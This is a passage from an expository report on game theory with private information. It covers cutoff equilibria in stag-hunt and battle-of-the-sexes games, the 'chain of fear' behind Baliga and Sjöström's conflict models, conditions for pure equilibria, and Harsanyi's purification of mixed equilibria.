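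Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, call this kind of spread a multiplier effect. In their model, two countries decide whether to buy weapons, and each would rather stay unarmed if the other does. They contrast it with Andrew Kydd's 1997 model, in which a few greedy states want war and the rest want only security. Because there is a gap between these types, the security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. The same is true of the four hunters. If the share with a safe payoff of 4 were below 1/15, the hunters with 2.8 would stay at Stag, and so would everybody else. Without gaps between the types, the spread can happen even when the types that start it are rare.

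In Example 1 the procedure has no such guarantee. The avoiding type leaves Bach when player 1 chooses it and returns when player 1 switches away. Types can move more than once, so the procedure may never stop.

### How much each player minds giving way

In 1992 Jeffrey Banks and Randall Calvert studied a battle of the sexes in which each player privately knows how much they mind going to the other's favourite event. Ganguly and Ray (2023) analyse a simple version in *Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk in a game*. Each player gets 1 from meeting at their own favourite event and 0 from not meeting. Meeting at the other's favourite is worth b to an easy-going type and a to a stubborn type, where 0 < a < b < 1. Each player is independently easy-going with probability r.

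Every type wants to match, so the switching procedure works here, and it stops immediately from either end. If all types of both players go to Bach, nobody gains by switching, and the same holds for Stravinsky. Baliga and Sjöström describe these equilibria, in which one player always gets their favourite, as efficient but asymmetric. They are efficient because neither player could be made better off without making the other worse off. The favoured player always gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, and any change would lower it.

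A symmetric equilibrium is one in which both players follow the same rule about their own favourite and the other's. Baliga and Sjöström report that Banks and Calvert's game has only one, and that it involves randomising and is inefficient. Ganguly and Ray's results show that the randomising depends on r. Suppose that stubborn types insist on their favourite and easy-going types give way. A player who insists meets only an easy-going partner, and so expects r. A player who gives way meets only a stubborn partner, and so expects a(1−r) if stubborn and b(1−r) if easy-going. The plan is an equilibrium when

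a/(1+a) ≤ r ≤ b/(1+b).

In this range the only symmetric equilibrium is pure. When r is below this range, the easy-going types still give way and the stubborn types randomise. When r is above it, the stubborn types still insist and the easy-going types randomise.

The pure equilibrium is inefficient too. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) uses a = 0.65, b = 0.9 and r = 0.4, so r is within the range of 0.39 to 0.47. The players meet only if their types differ, which happens 48% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 0.456. Two stubborn players each go to their own favourite, and two easy-going players each go to the other's, so they miss each other. Both players would be better off if they always went to Bach, since player 1 would get 1 and player 2 would expect 0.75.

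The switching procedure finds the two extreme equilibria but misses any in between. With a = 0.65, b = 0.9 and r = 0.4, the symmetric equilibrium lies between all-Bach and all-Stravinsky, so an analyst has to find it by checking plans.

### Common mistakes

When types are correlated, it is a mistake to give all of a player's types the same belief. In the earlier example of the wood with only one good patch for hares, the hunters are never both Hs. Suppose that both are Cs with probability 0.4 and exactly one is an H with probability 0.6, so each hunter is a C with probability 0.7. Using 0.7 as the belief of every type would suggest that the Cs can hunt stag together at x = 2, since 0.7 is above 2/3. But a C should believe that the other hunter is a C with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the Cs plan to hunt stag, a C's expected payoff is then 2.29 from Stag and 2.57 from Hare, so a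 C would rather hunt hare.

Another mistake is to assign a single action to a player who has several types. Slantchev's notes contain an example. Player 1 has a common type with probability 0.9 and a rare type with probability 0.1, and chooses between U and D, while player 2 chooses between L and R. The rare type gets 1 more from D than from U whatever player 2 does. Slantchev's table has only two rows for player 1, U and D, and lists (U, L) as an equilibrium. But the rare type gets 0 there and would get 1 by switching to D. In the correct equilibrium, the common type plays U, the rare type plays D, and player 2 plays L, since player 2's expected payoff is 1.6 from L and 0 from R.

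The analysis also has to include types that everybody knows have not occurred. Osborne gives an example with two actions, L and R, and three possible situations. If both players choose L, each gets 2, and if both choose R, each gets 1. If their actions differ, both get 0, except that in the first situation player 1 gets 3 for playing R against L, so R is dominant for player 1 there. Player 1 can tell the first situation from the other two, and player 2 can tell the third from the other two.

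Suppose that the third situation holds, so both players know that the first does not. Everybody playing L would be an equilibrium if we left the first situation out of the model, but it is not one when all three are included. A player 2 who cannot rule out the first situation gives it a probability of 3/4. L then gives them an expected payoff of at most 1/2 and R at least 3/4, so they choose R. Outside the first situation, player 1 thinks there is a 3/4 chance of facing this type of player 2, and by the same calculation also chooses R. In the third situation, player 2 expects this and chooses R as well. Each player gets 1, although both know that they would each get 2 if both played L.

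## Finding cutoff equilibria when types form a continuum

If a hunter's safe payoff can be any number in a range, the hunter has infinitely many plans, so an analyst cannot list them all. If types are independent, though, any equilibrium plan is to hunt stag when the safe payoff is below some threshold and hare when it is above. The analyst then has to find only one threshold for each hunter.

### Why best replies are cutoffs

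Suppose each hunter's safe payoff x is an independent draw from a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability of a safe payoff of x or less. F is continuous, so no single value has positive probability. Each hunter learns their own x, and both know F.

Let p be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag. As in the game with a known x, a hunter's gain from choosing Hare over Stag is

x − 3p.

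Because the draws are independent, every type assigns the same probability p to the other player hunting stag. The gain from hunting hare instead of stag, x − 3p, therefore rises one for one with the safe payoff x. The best reply to any strategy is to hunt stag if x is below 3p and hare if x is above it. The type at exactly 3p is indifferent, but its choice does not matter because it has probability zero.

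This is a cutoff strategy with cutoff 3p. The argument requires the hunters' types to be independent, but it doesn't require the hunters to want to match. *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2003) studies games in which a player's payoff from an action is their own type plus some effect of what the others do. If types are independent, every best reply is a cutoff strategy, whatever the shape of that effect, and the result still holds when types have limited correlation.

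### One equation for the equilibria

If the column hunter uses the cutoff b, they hunt stag with probability F(b), so the row hunter's best cutoff is 3F(b). An equilibrium is a pair of cutoffs a and b with a = 3F(b) and b = 3F(a). The two must be equal. If a were smaller than b, then F(a) would be no larger than F(b), so b = 3F(a) would be no larger than 3F(b) = a, which is a contradiction. Both hunters therefore use the same cutoff, and it solves

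x* = 3F(x*).

At least one solution always exists. The difference 3F(x) − x is at least zero at x = 0 and at most zero at x = 3, and it has no jumps, so it must equal zero at some x from 0 to 3.

In an interior equilibrium, some types hunt stag and others hunt hare. The two corner cases are easier to check directly. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium when no type has a safe payoff above 3, since Hare is dominant for such types. Everyone hunting hare is an equilibrium when no type has a safe payoff below 0, since Stag is dominant for those types. These corner equilibria are the solutions x* = 3 and x* = 0 of the same equation.

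### Four uniform distributions

A uniform distribution spreads the safe payoffs evenly over a range from a to b. With L for the length b − a, F(x) = (x − a)/L inside the range, and the equation gives

x* = −3a/(L − 3).

The result counts only if it lies inside the range. Four examples behave quite differently:

| Range of safe payoffs | Hare dominant | Stag dominant | Value of the formula | Equilibria |
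|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 4.5 | 25% | 25% | 1.5 | cutoff 1.5 |
| −0.6 to 5.4 | 40% | 10% | 0.6 | cutoff 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 2.7 | none | none | 1.5 | all Stag, all Hare, cutoff 1.5 |
| 0.6 to 3.3 | 11% | none | 6, outside the range | all Hare |

On the first range, a partner with cutoff 1.5 hunts stag with probability 3/6 = 0.5. A hunter with a safe payoff of 1.5 then gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from Stag and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 from Hare, so this type is indifferent, as a cutoff equilibrium requires. Neither everyone hunting stag nor everyone hunting hare is an equilibrium, because some hunters prefer hare and others prefer stag whatever their partner does.

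On the second range, every safe payoff is 0.9 higher. A partner with cutoff 0.6 hunts stag with probability 1.2/6 = 0.2, and a hunter at the cutoff gets 0.8 from either action. The share of hunters who hunt stag falls from 50% to 20%. Half of this fall is the direct effect of higher safe payoffs, since 35% would hunt stag if they still expected their partner to do so half the time. The other half occurs because each hunter expects the other to be less willing to hunt stag.

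The third range contains only types that want to match, so both corners are equilibria. At the interior cutoff of 1.5, the partner hunts stag with probability 1.2/2.4 = 0.5, so hunting stag yields an expected 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. But this equilibrium is as unstable as the mixed equilibrium of the game with a known x. If a hunter thinks the partner's cutoff is 1.6, the best reply is 1.625. The best reply to that is higher still, and repeated best replies lead to everyone hunting stag. If the starting cutoff is slightly below 1.5, they lead to everyone hunting hare. On the first range, by contrast, the best reply to 1.6 is 1.55, which is closer to the equilibrium.

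On the fourth range, the formula gives a cutoff of 6, but nobody has a safe payoff that high. Everyone hunting stag is not an equilibrium because hunters with safe payoffs between 3 and 3.3 prefer hare whatever others do. Everyone hunting hare is an equilibrium because every safe payoff is positive, so it is the only one.

### The chain of fear

The fourth result is surprising because nobody ever hunts stag, even though Hare is a dominant action for only 0.3/2.7 of the hunters, or one in nine. The other eight in nine would rather hunt stag with a partner than hunt hare, and two such hunters meet 79% of the time. Even the hunters for whom Hare is dominant are worse off, since they get at most 3.3 when everybody hunts hare and would get 4 if everybody hunted stag.

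The reason is a chain of fear, which spreads from type to type as it did among the hunters with four possible safe payoffs. Hunters with safe payoffs above 3 hunt hare, so the chance of finding a partner is at most 8/9. That is too low for hunters just below 3, who hunt hare too, and so on down the range:

| Round | Only hunters with safe payoffs below this can still hunt stag | Greatest chance of finding a partner |
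|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0 |

Each threshold is three times the chance in the row above it. By the seventh round, the threshold has dropped below 0.6, the lowest safe payoff any player can have.

In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) trace the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a few people who enjoy conquest force everyone else to be aggressive in self-defence. The economist Thomas Schelling later described a similar spiral, in which each side attacks because it fears the other is about to.

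The chain gives a stronger prediction than equilibrium usually does because it requires only that each hunter is rational, believes the other is rational, believes the other believes this, and so on for enough rounds. It does not assume that the hunters expect the same equilibrium.

The number of rounds depends on how rare the types for whom Hare is dominant are. If the top of the range is 3.01 instead of 3.3, Hare is dominant for one hunter in 241. All-Hare is still the only equilibrium, but the chain needs eighteen more rounds after the first. I doubt that many people reason that far. The equilibrium is unique even if they don't, because under any other pair of plans some type would gain by changing its action. If the top of the range is exactly 3, the chain never starts, and hunting stag together is an equilibrium again.

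Types that always hunt stag can stop the chain. On the first range, fear lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.25, 1.88, 1.69 and so on. The types that always hunt stag also encourage those with slightly better hares to do the same, which starts a second chain that rises from 0 to 0.75, 1.13, 1.31 and so on. Both chains converge to 1.5. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström call the first chain the hawkish cascade and the second the dovish cascade, and show that together they determine what every type does if the types are spread out enough.

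The chain also requires doubt on both sides. Suppose the row hunter's safe payoff is still private and between 0.6 and 3.3, but everyone knows that the column hunter's is 2. The column hunter needs a 2/3 chance of a partner. If all the row hunter's types below 3 hunt stag, the chance is 8/9, so the column hunter hunts stag, and those types do best to hunt stag too. The chain doesn't start because the row hunter has no doubt about the column hunter's safe payoff.

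### The multiplier condition

Even when some types have a dominant action, the chain can still stop partway. In their 2004 model of an arms race, Baliga and Sjöström found a condition that determines whether it does. Each country privately knows its cost w of buying new weapons. A country that arms alone gains m, and a country that stays unarmed against an armed neighbour loses v. Costs are independent and range from 0 to some maximum below v, so every country would arm if it were sure that its neighbour would. A country with a cost below m arms whatever its neighbour does.

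The multiplier condition is that

F(w) × v ≥ w for every possible cost w,

where F(w) is the probability of a cost of w or less. To see why it matters, suppose that only countries with costs below w arm. A country whose cost is exactly w would then gain

F(w) × v + (1 − F(w)) × m − w

by arming. Under the condition this is positive, so the country arms too, and no cutoff can hold. Baliga and Sjöström proved that every country then arms in the only equilibrium, however small m is, as long as it is positive. If the condition fails, there is an equilibrium in which some countries stay unarmed, provided that m is small enough. They also showed that letting the countries exchange messages first can make an arms race very unlikely even when the condition holds.

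The fourth range has the same best replies as this model if hunting hare counts as arming and w = 3.3 − x, m = 0.3 and v = 3.3. Costs are then uniform between 0 and 2.7, and the condition becomes 3.3w/2.7 ≥ w, which holds for every w. Any distribution in which low costs are at least as common as high ones, including any uniform distribution, satisfies the condition.

The condition fails when too few hunters have high safe payoffs for the fear of a partner choosing Hare to spread. Suppose that 98% of hunters have safe payoffs spread evenly between 1.5 and 2, and the other 2% have safe payoffs spread evenly between 2 and 3.3. The highest safe payoff is still 3.3, and there are no gaps between the types. At x = 2, however, w is 1.3, while F(w) × v is only 0.02 × 3.3 = 0.066. The chain of hunters switching to Hare stops at a cutoff of 2.985, so more than 99% of hunters go for the stag. There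 is also an equilibrium in which every hunter chooses Hare.

Private information about payoffs therefore gives a single equilibrium only if the uncertainty is large. If independent types cluster around one value, the equilibria of the game where that value is known survive, as Harsanyi's 1973 work on small disturbances implies.

### The general model

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, put these ideas in a more general form. Two players each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Each player's type is a number h, the player's hostility, and the player's own payoffs are:

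| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | h − c | h |
| **Dove** | −d | 0 |

Both players know c and d, but each knows only their own h. A player who thinks the other will play Dove with probability δ gains

h + (d − c)(1 − δ)

by playing Hawk instead of Dove. If d is larger than c, the actions are strategic complements, as in the stag hunt. If c is larger than d, they are strategic substitutes, as in chicken, a game in which each player would rather back down if the other is going to be aggressive.

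Subtracting 4 from every payoff puts the running game in this form without changing any best reply. Stag then gives 0 against Stag and −4 against Hare, while Hare gives x − 3 against Stag and x − 4 against Hare. This matches their table, with Hare as Hawk, h = x − 3, c = 1 and d = 4. So d − c = 3, and the gain formula becomes x − 3 + 3(1 − p) = x − 3p, as before. Hunters with safe payoffs above 3 have h above 0, and Baliga and Sjöström call them dominant strategy hawks. Hunters with safe payoffs below 0 have h below c − d = −3, so they always play Dove.

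The model also allows types to be correlated and the players to differ. Each player's hostility is the sum of a publicly known part and a private part. F(s|t) is the probability that a player whose private part is t assigns to the other player's private part being at most s. Baliga and Sjöström assume that F(s|t) never rises with t, so a higher private part never makes a player expect a less hostile opponent.

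They show that a cutoff equilibrium exists if a player's gain from Hawk rises with their own hostility whenever the other player uses a cutoff. This condition always holds when d is larger than c, because a more hostile player likes Hawk more and also expects more hawkishness from the other. To prove existence, they fix a cutoff for player 2, find player 1's best cutoff against it, and compute the gain from Hawk for the player 2 type at the original cutoff. They then move player 2's cutoff from the lowest type to the highest. If the lowest type gains from Hawk when the cutoff is there, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 always plays Hawk. If the highest type still prefers Dove when the cutoff is there, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 always plays Dove. Otherwise the gain must be zero at some cutoff in between, and that cutoff gives an equilibrium.

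The uniqueness theorem uses two rates of change. F₁ is the rate at which F(s|t) rises with s, which is the density of the other player's private part. F₂ is the rate at which F(s|t) changes with t, which is zero or negative. If d is larger than c and

F₁(s|t) + F₂(s|t) < 1/(d − c) for all s and t,

then there is exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and both players use cutoffs in it.

The proof looks at each player's reaction curve, which gives that player's best cutoff for every cutoff the other might use. Its slope is

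(d − c)F₁ / (1 − (d − c)F₂),

and the condition makes this less than 1. Suppose there were two equilibria. Going from one to the other, player 1's cutoff would have to change by less than player 2's, because player 1's reaction curve has a slope below 1. By the same reasoning, player 2's would have to change by less than player 1's. Both cannot be true, so the curves cross only once. Baliga and Sjöström then rule out equilibria without cutoffs. They take the lowest type that plays Hawk and the highest type that plays Dove, and use the same condition to show that for at least one player the two coincide. That player therefore uses a cutoff, and the best reply to a cutoff is a cutoff.

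With independent types, F₂ is zero, and in the running game the condition is that the density of safe payoffs stays below 1/3. For a uniform distribution, this means a range longer than 3. The first two examples, with ranges of length 6, satisfy the condition. The third violates it and has three equilibria. The fourth also violates it, with a density of 1/2.7 (about 0.37), but has only one equilibrium, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The multiplier condition covers this case. For normally distributed safe payoffs, the density condition holds when the standard deviation is more than about 1.2, whatever the mean.

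The number 3 is also the distance between the safe payoffs at which Stag and Hare become dominant, so any uniform range that passes the test must include some types with a dominant action. Baliga and Sjöström prove that their general condition also guarantees dominant types of at least one kind. If the only dominant types are hawks, everyone plays Hawk. The 2007 draft of the paper, *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, had assumed that both kinds exist.

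Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, apply the result to preemptive war. Suppose two countries each hold half of a resource worth 1. War costs each of them 0.2, and each wins with probability 0.5, except that a country which attacks alone wins with probability 0.8. Attacking also has a private cost. Against a peaceful neighbour, attacking gives 0.6 minus the private cost, and staying peaceful gives 0.5. Against an attacker, attacking gives 0.3 minus the private cost, and staying peaceful gives 0. So countries with private costs between 0.1 and 0.3 want to match their neighbour's action. If private costs are independent and uniform between 0.08 and 0.29, the range is wider than 0.2, and the only equilibrium is for every country to attack, even though fewer than 10% would attack a neighbour they were sure was peaceful.

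### When one player has the worse reputation

Hunters with the same safe payoff can act differently when everyone knows that their payoffs come from different distributions. Suppose everyone knows that the row hunter's safe payoff is uniform between −1.5 and 4.5 and the column hunter's is uniform between −0.9 and 5.1, so the column hunter's tends to be higher. The row hunter's cutoff is a = (b + 0.9)/2 and the column hunter's is b = (a + 1.5)/2, which gives a = 1.1 and b = 1.3. With a safe payoff of 1.2, the row hunter therefore hunts hare but the column hunter hunts stag.

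Baliga and Sjöström found this pattern for uniform types in general. A player expected to be less hostile is more aggressive than an equally hostile opponent, because that player has more to fear. The column hunter still hunts stag less often overall than the row hunter, with probability 0.37 against 0.43, because the column hunter's safe payoffs are higher on average.

### What correlation does

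If the hunters' safe payoffs are correlated, different types have different beliefs, and the equation for a symmetric cutoff becomes

x* = 3F(x*|x*).

The right-hand side now depends on the probability that a hunter at the cutoff assigns to the other having a lower safe payoff. Baliga and Sjöström identify two opposing effects. Correlation makes a hunter think the other is probably similar, so a small change in the other's cutoff can affect many of the types the hunter expects to meet. This makes F₁ large, which works against uniqueness. But a hunter with a slightly lower safe payoff also expects a partner with a lower one and is less afraid, which makes F₂ negative and favours uniqueness.

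For normally distributed payoffs, the second effect wins. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, studied two-by-two coordination games in which each player privately knows a random addition to their own payoffs. In the running game, Ui's condition is that the standard deviation of the safe payoff is more than about

1.2 × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)),

where r is the correlation between the two hunters' safe payoffs. The minimum is 1.2 for independent types, 0.69 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.9. So a single equilibrium can come either from large independent differences between the players or from small differences that are highly correlated. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's work on players who see the same payoffs with slight errors covers the second case.

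An example shows how correlation strengthens the chain of fear. Suppose safe payoffs are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. If they are independent, there are three equilibria. In one, the cutoff is 2.89 and 96% of hunters go for the stag. In another, almost nobody does. The third lies between them, with a cutoff of 2.45, and is unstable.

Now suppose the correlation between types is 0.8. A hunter with a safe payoff of 2.8 will hunt stag only if the other hunter is at least 93% likely to do the same. With independent types, this hunter put the chance that the other always hunts hare at 2.3%. With correlated types the chance is 11.5%, because the other probably has good hares too, so this hunter hunts hare even if all the remaining types would hunt stag. Hunters with slightly lower safe payoffs then face a higher chance that the other hunts hare, so they switch to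 hare too. This repeats for lower and lower payoffs until it reaches the only equilibrium, a cutoff of about 0.45, and only about one hunter in a thousand has a safe payoff that low.

Correlation between types can also restore multiple equilibria. When safe payoffs are spread evenly between −1.5 and 4.5, as in the first range, independent types give a single equilibrium. Suppose instead that there are six woods, each covering one unit of the range, and that the two hunters always come from the same wood. Each hunter's safe payoff has the same distribution as before. But a hunter with a safe payoff of 2.4 now knows that the other's is between 1.5 and 2.5, so neither has a dominant action and both know it. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria in this wood, and also in the wood with safe payoffs between 0.5 and 1.5.

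The chain cannot cross from one wood to the next, so each wood can have its own convention. In one equilibrium, hunters with safe payoffs between 0.5 and 1.5 hunt hare, while those between 1.5 and 2.5 hunt stag even though their safe payoffs are higher. This is not a cutoff strategy. It remains an equilibrium even if hunters are not certain that they come from the same wood. If one time in twenty the partner comes from a wood chosen at random, a hunter in a stag-hunting wood still has a partner who hunts stag at least 95% of the time, which is enough to make stag worthwhile for any safe payoff up to 2.85. In a hare-hunting wood the chance is at most 5%, which is too low for any safe payoff above 0.15.

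## When a pure equilibrium must exist, and what becomes of mixed ones

Every stag hunt so far in this report has had at least one pure equilibrium, but the couple choosing between Bach and Stravinsky had no pure equilibrium when player 2 probably wanted to avoid player 1. Nash's theorem, applied to Harsanyi's lottery game, guarantees an equilibrium when there are finitely many types and actions, but the players may have to randomise. Theorists have found three sets of conditions that each guarantee a pure equilibrium, so an analyst can often tell before searching whether a game might lack one.

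### Independent types without atoms

Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal proved in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982) that a game with finitely many players and actions has a pure equilibrium if each player's private observation is independent of the other players' observations and payoffs and has no atoms, meaning that no single observation has positive probability. The result holds even if the players do not want to match each other's actions.

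The proof turns an equilibrium in which players randomise into a pure one. A type randomises only between actions it likes equally, so it loses nothing by always playing one of them. The other players care only about the overall probability of each action. Because no single type has positive probability, one can divide the indifferent types among the actions without changing those probabilities.

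If player 2 wants to meet with probability 0.2, the couple's game has only one equilibrium. Player 1 goes to Bach with probability 1/3, the meeting type of player 2 goes to Stravinsky, and the avoiding type goes to Bach with probability 5/12. Now suppose each player woke at a uniformly random moment within the same hour, independently of the other, and only they know when. Player 1 can go to Bach if they woke in the first 20 minutes and to Stravinsky otherwise, and the avoiding type can do the same with a cutoff of 25 minutes. Everyone faces the same probabilities as before without anyone randomising, so the game now has a pure equilibrium.

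Aumann called private information of this kind a secret roulette wheel. *Purification and Independence* (Greinecker and Podczeck, 2013) uses this idea to give short proofs for games with infinitely many actions, where private information must be not only atomless but much more finely spread.

A pure equilibrium can also fail to exist when the players' signals are not independent. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Radner and Rosenthal gave the players signals x₁ and x₂, spread evenly over all pairs with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Either player can hold the other to an even chance by tossing the coin, so in equilibrium almost every type must think the other equally likely to show heads or tails. A player 1 with signal 0.3 knows only that x₂ lies between 0.3 and 1, so player 2 must show heads on exactly half of that interval. The same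 holds for the interval from 0.31 to 1, and for every other starting point. Player 2 must therefore show heads on half of every interval, however short, and no rule that assigns heads or tails to each signal can do that.

But a rule can come close. If player 2 switches between heads and tails at every thousandth, nearly all types of player 1 face almost even odds. Aumann and colleagues proved in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) that such approximate pure equilibria exist under much weaker conditions on the players' information.

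A pure equilibrium can still be guaranteed when players' information is correlated in certain ways. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), required only that players' information be independent given a common circumstance, provided that the circumstance has finitely many possible values and is the only link between one player's payoffs and another's information. The hunters from the six woods meet these conditions if they draw their safe payoffs independently within each wood.

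A type can also consist of several numbers. Suppose a hunter privately knows both the safe payoff x and the value s of a shared stag. Stag yields ps on average and Hare yields x + p, so the hunter chooses Stag when x ≤ p(s − 1). The cutoff is now a line that divides the possible pairs of s and x. *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibrium for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types* (Huot and Edalat, 2023) studies such threshold strategies for independent types and payoffs that are linear in the type, and shows that a pure equilibrium exists under mild conditions.

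### Strategic complements

If Stag never becomes less attractive when more of the other player's types choose it, a pure equilibrium exists even with infinitely many types. The switching procedure relies on the same condition, but it may never stop when there are infinitely many types, so the proof uses a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955.

The idea is easiest to see for a function f that maps numbers from 0 to 3 into the same range and never falls as its input rises. Let b be the smallest number that is at least as large as every x with f(x) ≥ x. For each such x, f(b) ≥ f(x) ≥ x, so f(b) ≥ b because b is the smallest upper bound. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(b)) ≥ f(b), so f(b) is itself one of these x's, and f(b) ≤ b. Hence f(b) = b.

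This argument doesn't require f to be continuous, so the cutoff equation x* = 3F(x*) has a solution even when some safe payoffs have positive probability. For the earlier hunters with safe payoffs of 1, 2.2, 2.8 and 4, the largest solution is 1.2, and only those with a safe payoff of 1 hunt stag, the same result as the switching procedure gave. The argument also works for whole plans instead of numbers if we rank one plan above another when every type that hunts stag in the lower plan also does so in the higher one.

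Vives applied this approach to Bayesian games with general types and actions in 1990, and Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory in the same year. In 2007, Timothy Van Zandt and Vives added the conditions that higher types find higher actions more attractive and expect the other players' types to be higher too. Under these conditions, players with higher types take higher actions in the largest and smallest equilibria.

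The six woods satisfy these conditions if a lower safe payoff counts as a higher type. In the largest equilibrium, everyone with a safe payoff below 2.5 hunts stag, and in the smallest, everyone with a safe payoff below 0.5 does. The equilibrium without a single cutoff lies between these two.

### Best replies that rise with type

Athey (2001) shows that a pure equilibrium exists if, whenever the other players use plans in which higher types take higher actions, a player's best reply has the same form. The analyst can then describe a plan by its jump points, the types at which the action changes. With two actions there is one jump point, the cutoff. The result doesn't require types to be independent or players to want to match each other's actions.

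If no single type has positive probability, a small change in one player's jump points changes the probabilities of that player's actions only slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives jump points that are best replies to each other. Baliga and Sjöström's existence proof is this argument for two players and two actions. The argument doesn't require players to want to match, so it also covers chicken, unless types are so strongly correlated that a more hostile player expects a more hostile opponent and backs down.

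In 2003 David McAdams extended Athey's result to multidimensional types and actions, and in 2011 Reny extended it further in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*.

The table shows which conditions hold in the examples so far:

| Game | Independent types, no atoms | Strategic complements | Best replies rise with type, no atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt with types C and H | no | yes | no |
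| Stag hunt, independent safe payoffs from a continuous range | yes | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt, both hunters from the same wood | within each wood | yes | yes |
| Battle of the sexes, stubborn and easy-going types | no | yes | no |
| Battle of the sexes, player 2 may want to avoid player 1 | no | no | no |
| The same, with an independent, continuous private taste for Bach added | yes | no | yes |

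The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The fifth game satisfies none of them, yet it has a pure equilibrium whenever the probability that player 2 wants to meet is at least 1/3.

### A game with no equilibrium, even approximately

When there are infinitely many types, a game may have no equilibrium, even if players can randomise. Robert Simon found a three-player example in 2003. Hellman's *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014) gives one with two players, two actions and a common prior.

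Each type in Hellman's game is an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. The payoffs are arranged so that each type in effect plays against just one type of the other player, whose sequence is the same with the first term removed. That type in turn plays against the type whose sequence lacks the first two terms, and so on. Each player chooses U or D. For a type whose sequence starts with +1, U yields 1 against U and 0 against D, while D always yields 0.3, so its best reply to an opponent whose action is certain is to match that action. For a type whose sequence starts with −1, D yields 1 against U and 0 against D, while U always yields 0.7, so its best reply to such an opponent is the opposite action.

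Suppose the game had an equilibrium. Two types play against any given type t, one starting with +1 and the other with −1. The first plays U if t plays U with probability above 0.3, and the second plays U if that probability is below 0.7, so at least one of them does not randomise. If t does not randomise, neither does any type that plays against it. So almost no type randomises. Changing the sign of any one term in a type's sequence must then reverse its action, because one link in the chain changes from matching to opposing or back.

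But if a plan is measurable, meaning regular enough for its actions to have probabilities, a plan that looks at only the first N terms can approximate it as closely as one likes. That approximation ignores changes to later terms, so it would be wrong half the time. Hellman proved that there is no approximate equilibrium either. For any margin below 1/50, when the highest payoff is 1, some type could always gain more than the margin by switching. *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2018) describes a three-player game with the same defect. That game does have equilibria in plans that are not measurable.

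*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) shows that a game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium, perhaps a mixed one, when one condition holds. There must be a distribution with independent types such that any set of types with probability zero under it also has probability zero under the beliefs of every type of every player. The result holds with or without a common prior. A version of Hellman's game violates the condition because uncountably many types are each certain of facing a different opponent type, and no distribution can give positive probability to all of them.

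A game in which two hunters both see the same safe payoff x, drawn from a continuous range, also violates the condition. But it has a simple equilibrium in which both hunt stag whenever x is at most 3. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, explain the difference for games in which each type considers only finitely many situations possible. In these games, an equilibrium must exist if a countable list of yes-or-no questions can settle everything that is common knowledge between the players. The digits of the shared x provide such a list, but none exists for Hellman's endless chains. Hellman's example doesn't show that equilibria can fail to exist when every type wants to match, because it depends on half the types wanting to mismatch.

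### Harsanyi's reading of the mixed equilibrium

People do not seem to toss coins before acting, and a player who is indifferent in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to choose exactly the probabilities that keep the other player indifferent. Harsanyi answered both objections in 1973 by supposing that the payoffs in the table are only approximate, and that each player has small private inclinations that the others cannot see.

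In Harsanyi's theorem, the game has finitely many players and actions, and each player's payoffs receive small random disturbances that only that player observes. The disturbances are independent across players and have continuous distributions. Almost every type then has a single best reply, so the equilibria of the disturbed game are pure. As the disturbances shrink to zero, every regular equilibrium of the original game, pure or mixed, is the limit of equilibria of the disturbed games. An equilibrium is regular if its defining equations determine it firmly enough that a small change in payoffs moves it only slightly. Harsanyi showed that in almost all games every equilibrium is regular. *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) gives a simpler argument under weaker technical conditions.

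In g(2), let each hunter's safe payoff be 2 + t, where t is private, independent and uniform between −e and e. Suppose that each hunts stag when t is below a cutoff c, and so with probability p = (c + e)/2e. Stag is a best reply when 2 + t ≤ 3p, so the cutoff must be c = 3p − 2. Substituting this into the formula for p gives

p = (2 − e)/(3 − 2e).

| e | Safe payoff at the cutoff | Probability of Stag |
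|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.125 | 0.708 |
| 0.1 | 2.036 | 0.679 |
| 0.01 | 2.003 | 0.668 |

The probability tends to 2/3, its value in the mixed equilibrium. With e = 0.3, a hunter whose safe payoff is 2 expects 2.83 from Stag and 2.71 from Hare, and so hunts stag without randomising. The other hunter does not know this payoff and puts the chance that the first will hunt stag at only 71%.

The same happens in the battle of the sexes. The ISEG slides add a private bonus, drawn uniformly between 0 and some small number, to each player's payoff from meeting at their favourite event. Each player chooses their favourite when their bonus is above a cutoff. If bonuses go up to 0.5, each player does so with probability 0.683, and as the range shrinks this probability tends to 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium.

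### What small independent doubts leave open

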